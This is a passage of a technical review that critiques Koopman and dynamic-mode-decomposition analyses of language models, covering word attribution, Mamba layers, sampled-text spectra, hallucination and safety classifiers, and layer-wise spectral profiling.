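GPT-4.1 provided the reference by ranking up to 20 influential words in each text. Two people also ranked words in 100 texts from each dataset, and they agreed with GPT-4.1 nearly as well as with each other. The table shows recall, the share of GPT-4.1's words that appear among a method's top 20 for reviews or top 10 for posts and headlines. Each range covers the three models. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, uses derivatives to attribute the output to the input words.

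| Texts | DMDIntel | Principal components | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.68–0.69 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Positive reviews | 0.75–0.76 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Hateful posts | 0.64–0.65 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Fake headlines | 0.74–0.76 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.60–0.61 |

On individual models, DMDIntel led principal components by 0 to 0.07, except on hateful posts with Mistral, where it trailed. Subtracting the template's contribution added 0.02 to 0.04 on reviews. DMDIntel took under two seconds per text, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for integrated gradients.

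DMDIntel did less well in a second test, in which Joshi and colleagues blanked out the top-ranked words and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. They ran this test on reviews and hateful posts, with nine combinations of model and class. DMDIntel's words caused the largest fall of the three methods in two combinations and the smallest in four, although they describe the method as consistently first or second. The words chosen using principal components caused the largest fall in four. This test is more relevant to how the models work than the comparison with GPT-4.1's lists, which show the words that look important to a reader but may not be the ones the classifier used.

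Neither test supports the autonomous model. If h(t+1) = A h(t) were true, the change at each token would be (A − I) h(t−1), which depends only on the previous state and not on the new word. The scores are useful because the change does include the new word's contribution. DMD supplies only the five directions for measuring the change, and principal components, which ignore token order, supply directions that work nearly as well.

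Joshi and colleagues do not report two useful baselines. The first, a direct check, would shuffle the recorded vectors before fitting A but leave the changes h(t) − h(t−1) as they were. If recall stayed the same, the dynamics would have contributed nothing. The second would rank words by the length of the change alone.

Joshi and colleagues report that the modes reconstruct the recorded vectors with an error of 6% to 13%, and conclude that the linear approximation is quite accurate. But each text has at most about 100 tokens, while the vectors have thousands of entries. With so few vectors, a matrix can usually fit every step exactly, even if the vectors are shuffled. They reduce the dimension first, but the error is informative only if far fewer dimensions remain than there are tokens. Predicting the second half of a text with a matrix fitted to the first half would properly test the approximation.

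### Selective state-space layers

Some language models replace all or part of their attention with layers that carry a state of fixed size. The best known of these is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Each channel of a Mamba layer keeps a short list of numbers and updates them by

hᵢ(t+1) = e^{−aᵢΔ(t)} hᵢ(t) + bᵢ(t) u(t).

The positive number aᵢ stays fixed after training, but the layer computes the step size Δ(t) and the weight bᵢ(t) from its current input. This lets the layer keep or discard its state depending on the input, which is why it is called selective.

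For any input, the layer's update is linear in the state, with a diagonal matrix. The entries of the state and the constant function 1 therefore form an exact, finite dictionary for the layer's operator family. The matrices can be computed directly from the weights, so they aren't biased by correlations between words, as fitted matrices are.

With a = 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and a step size of 2.3 keeps only 10%. If most words produced the small step and full stops the large one, this would be the simplified GRU unit from earlier. Over several words, the step sizes simply add, so the share of an old value that survives is

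e^{−a × (sum of the step sizes since then)}.

It falls below 1% when the sum of the step sizes reaches 4.6/a. For a = 1, that takes about 460 ordinary words or two full stops. Such a unit's memory therefore spans a fixed total step size, and the number of words in that span depends on the text.

The multipliers e^{−aΔ} are always positive. A single unit of this kind can't track parity as the earlier example did, because that requires a multiplier of −1 whenever the input is a 1.

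**Stacked layers.** The second layer of a network receives the first layer's output, so its step sizes depend on the first layer's state. Each layer is linear in its own state, but the network is not linear in the combined state of its layers. Suppose one unit in the first layer records whether the text is inside a quotation, and a unit in the second layer keeps 99.9% of its value per word inside quotations and 10% outside. Removing one quotation mark would then change the second unit's multipliers for many later words. The multipliers from one text describe what the second layer kept on that text, but they are not fixed properties of the network.

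These multipliers determine how fast very small disturbances eventually fade. While the network reads a prompt, its upper layers can't affect its lower ones, so the Jacobian of the whole stack is block triangular, and its diagonal contains exactly these multipliers. Before fading, however, a disturbance can grow or linger as it moves up through the layers. For example, suppose a network has two layers, each with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the second receives the first's state as its input. After a brief input, the first layer's response falls below 1% of its peak in 7 steps, while the second layer's takes 12, counted from the same moment.

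Different opening texts can change the step sizes, so they are not small disturbances. Measuring how long a stacked network retains information about its opening still requires running it on different openings followed by the same text.

### Generating text

A very small model shows how sampling changes the spectrum. It has one linear unit, h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + u(t), and two tokens, +1 and −1. It chooses +1 with probability (1 + 0.4h)/2, which is always a valid probability if h starts between −2 and 2. The expected token is then 0.4h, so the expected next state is

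0.5h + 0.4h = 0.9h.

The averaged operator for this process therefore has an eigenvalue of 0.9, as in the earlier feedback loop, although the unit's own eigenvalue is still 0.5. Much of the memory is in the text, because a positive state makes a positive token more likely, and that token keeps the state positive.

Now suppose the model always chooses the more probable token. The process becomes autonomous, and the state settles at +2 or −2, depending on its initial sign, so the model stores one bit forever with the same weights. Any spectrum estimated from generated text therefore describes the network together with the rule for choosing tokens.

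In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe text generation as a hidden-state update driven by random sampling, but fit a Koopman operator without that random input. They treat the spread in the sizes of the operator's eigenvalues as a measure of how flexibly a model reasons. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this spread and the randomness of the model's output both dropped rapidly within the first 50 training steps, so they changed the training objective to favour a wider spread in better-than-average answers.

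Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2 on seven benchmarks that combine text and images, compared with 52.5 for the best earlier model of that size. This suggests the spread can be a useful training signal, but it doesn't show that the spread measures a property of the network alone. When a model's answers become more repetitive, so do its inputs, and the fitted eigenvalues can change even if the network responds to each token exactly as before.

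### Classifying text by its token dynamics

Another group of studies uses fitted operators to classify finished text. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, fit one matrix to factual text and another to hallucinated text, which is fluent but false. For a new text, they use each matrix to predict every token's vector from the previous token's vector. They assign the text to the class whose matrix has the smaller total error, and the threshold for this comparison is adjustable.

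A separate embedding model, not the model that wrote the text, turns the tokens into vectors. On summaries from the HaluEval dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) ranged from 80% to 99%, depending on the embedding model. On two other datasets, it was between 63% and 70%.

A sampled token returns to the model as an input, although Wilson and Akrout describe text generation as an autonomous system and treat sampling as part of the readout. The best result may also have explanations other than the dynamics of generation. The Llama-3 embeddings, which gave the 99%, use later tokens as well as earlier ones, so each vector may already contain information about the next. HaluEval's correct summaries come from a news dataset, while ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones, so the two matrices may partly distinguish writing styles.

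In *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026) apply the method to safe and unsafe text, with separate matrices for prompts and responses. For responses of at least 150 tokens, the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.0 on the Aegis dataset and 86.7 on the BeaverTails dataset. The prompts alone gave 83.4 on BeaverTails.

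Akrout and colleagues intend the prompt matrices to detect answers that are unsafe only in response to a particular question. However, the score adds the squared errors for the prompt to those for the response, so with a threshold of zero, each counts for or against safety independently of the other. The score can reflect an interaction between them only if the vectors already encode it.

Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, explain why the order of the tokens can help classify texts. If two systems have the same random noise, but one multiplies its state by 0.5 at each step and the other by −0.5, their states have the same distribution, so a classifier that ignores order can't tell them apart. A classifier that compares predictions can, and Akrout and Wilson prove that, for two stable linear systems with Gaussian noise,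 its error rate falls exponentially with sequence length. Consistent with this result, longer texts were generally easier to classify. With the smallest embedding model, accuracy on HaluEval was 80% overall and 92.5% on texts of at least 150 tokens.

None of these classifiers needs a correct spectrum, because two matrices can both be heavily biased by the inputs and still predict two kinds of text differently.

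### Looping a block on a fixed prompt

In a looped model, let H(k) stand for the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens after k passes through the repeated block. One more pass gives

H(k+1) = F(H(k), p),

where p is the prompt. Since p stays the same from pass to pass, this is the constant-input case, and the classical theory applies. H has to include every token, because attention mixes them during each pass. Following a single token would again leave out part of the state.

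The eigenvalues now describe how the computation settles. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.5 covers 99% of the distance to its final value in 7 passes. If the model stops after 16 passes, a component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 still has 19% of the distance left. The eigenvalues don't measure how long the model retains the prompt, because the prompt is available on every pass.

Each prompt gives the loop its own spectrum, and can affect both how fast the loop settles and how many final values are possible. If the repeated block contained the earlier tanh unit that stores a bit, some prompts would leave that unit with two possible final values and others with only one. Starting the loop from several states would reveal this. Each new token lengthens the text, so the next loop is a different autonomous system.

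### Treating depth as time

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the layers don't apply the same rule repeatedly. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues therefore fit a separate matrix for each layer in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026), using a single pass over many inputs before training starts. The share of eigenvalues with a modulus between 0.90 and 1.05 predicted which training runs would fail, with a score of 0.995 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An eigenvalue near 1 here means only that a layer hardly damps the signals passing through it, and doesn't show that the network has a long memory.

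Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, study trained transformers in a similar way and include an input. They follow one token up through the layers by

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + u(ℓ) + m(x(ℓ) + u(ℓ)),

where x(ℓ) is the token's state at layer ℓ, u(ℓ) is what attention adds to it, and m is the feed-forward part of the layer. They then fit A and B by DMDc with a nonlinear dictionary, usually of 32 observables, separately for each layer they analyse.

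Dhor and Chen reduce the attention inputs to 64 leading directions. Without this step, the largest model would have had only about 1.5 samples for each fitted parameter. They warn that a matrix fitted to so little data can match the data exactly while its spectrum "estimates nothing". The same concern applies to DMDIntel's matrices, each fitted to a single short text.

Dhor and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2) for M samples, so quadrupling the data halves the error. Since the true eigenvalues of a trained transformer are unknown, they fit each half of the data separately and measure how much the two spectra differ.

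| Model | Measured exponent | Reduction in the difference with four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | 50% |

For Qwen, the largest difference between matched eigenvalues shrank with an exponent matching the predicted −0.5, but the median difference shrank more slowly, with an exponent of −0.338. Agreement between halves also doesn't rule out bias. Two long recordings of the earlier linear unit with correlated inputs would both give an eigenvalue close to 0.966, although the unit's own eigenvalue is 0.5.

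The theorem's conditions hold only approximately. The theorem requires a dictionary that is closed under the dynamics, but the nonlinear function m acts on the state and the input together. This rules out an exact additive model that includes the state, as with the tanh unit. The theory also defines the spectrum as an average over attention inputs that are uncorrelated with the state, but the strongest correlation between a combination of observables and a combination of attention inputs was 0.82 in GPT-2 and about 0.95 in the other two models.

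To see how much this matters, Dhor and Chen removed the part of each attention input that the state could predict, then refitted the model. The spectrum changed 5.2 to 9.1 times as much as it differed between the two halves of the data. The earlier feedback loop explains this. If a layer computes 0.5x + u and attention adds u = 0.4x + e, where e is independent of x, a fit that uses u gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 and a fit that uses only e gives 0.9. The first describes how a change in the token's state carries over if attention adds the same vector as before, while the second also includes the change in attention that usually goes with it. Both fits are legitimate, and Dhor and Chen treat the one with u as the main fit but leave the choice open.

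**Removing modes from GPT-2.** Dhor and Chen tested whether the modes correspond to recognisable parts of a computation, using a task that other researchers had already analysed in detail. GPT-2 small reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. They removed selected directions from the hidden state at layer 9, over 4,096 prompts, and measured how much of this preference disappeared.

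| Directions removed | Koopman modes | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 60% |
| 32 | 41% | 67% |

Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%, so the modes contain information that the model uses. But principal components, which involve no dynamics, were much more effective. The choice of modes was also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the analysis on independent samples and compared the 16 most influential modes, the median overlap was only 0.29, where 1 means the modes span the same space.

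They attribute the gap between the two methods to non-normality. Principal components are always perpendicular, but the eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not, so the two sets of directions can't coincide. Principal components capture what varies most at one layer, while Koopman modes are meant to capture what passes between layers. If that is right, the advantage of principal components should shrink when the task is to predict a more distant layer. The advantage fell from 0.48 for the next layer to 0.12 for nine layers ahead, where 0 means no advantage, but the Koopman modes never overtook the principal components.

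Dhor and Chen conclude that the spectrum is a "model-intrinsic fingerprint", and "not a decomposition into human-legible mechanisms". The fingerprint is also hard to use for comparing models. They proposed calling two models different when their spectra differ by more than the spectra from two halves of the data do. By that rule, three copies of the small model Pythia-160M, trained identically except for their random starting weights, counted as different in all nine comparisons. The copies did tend to have closer spectra than models from different families, so Dhor and Chen suggest using such copies to decide how large a difference should count.
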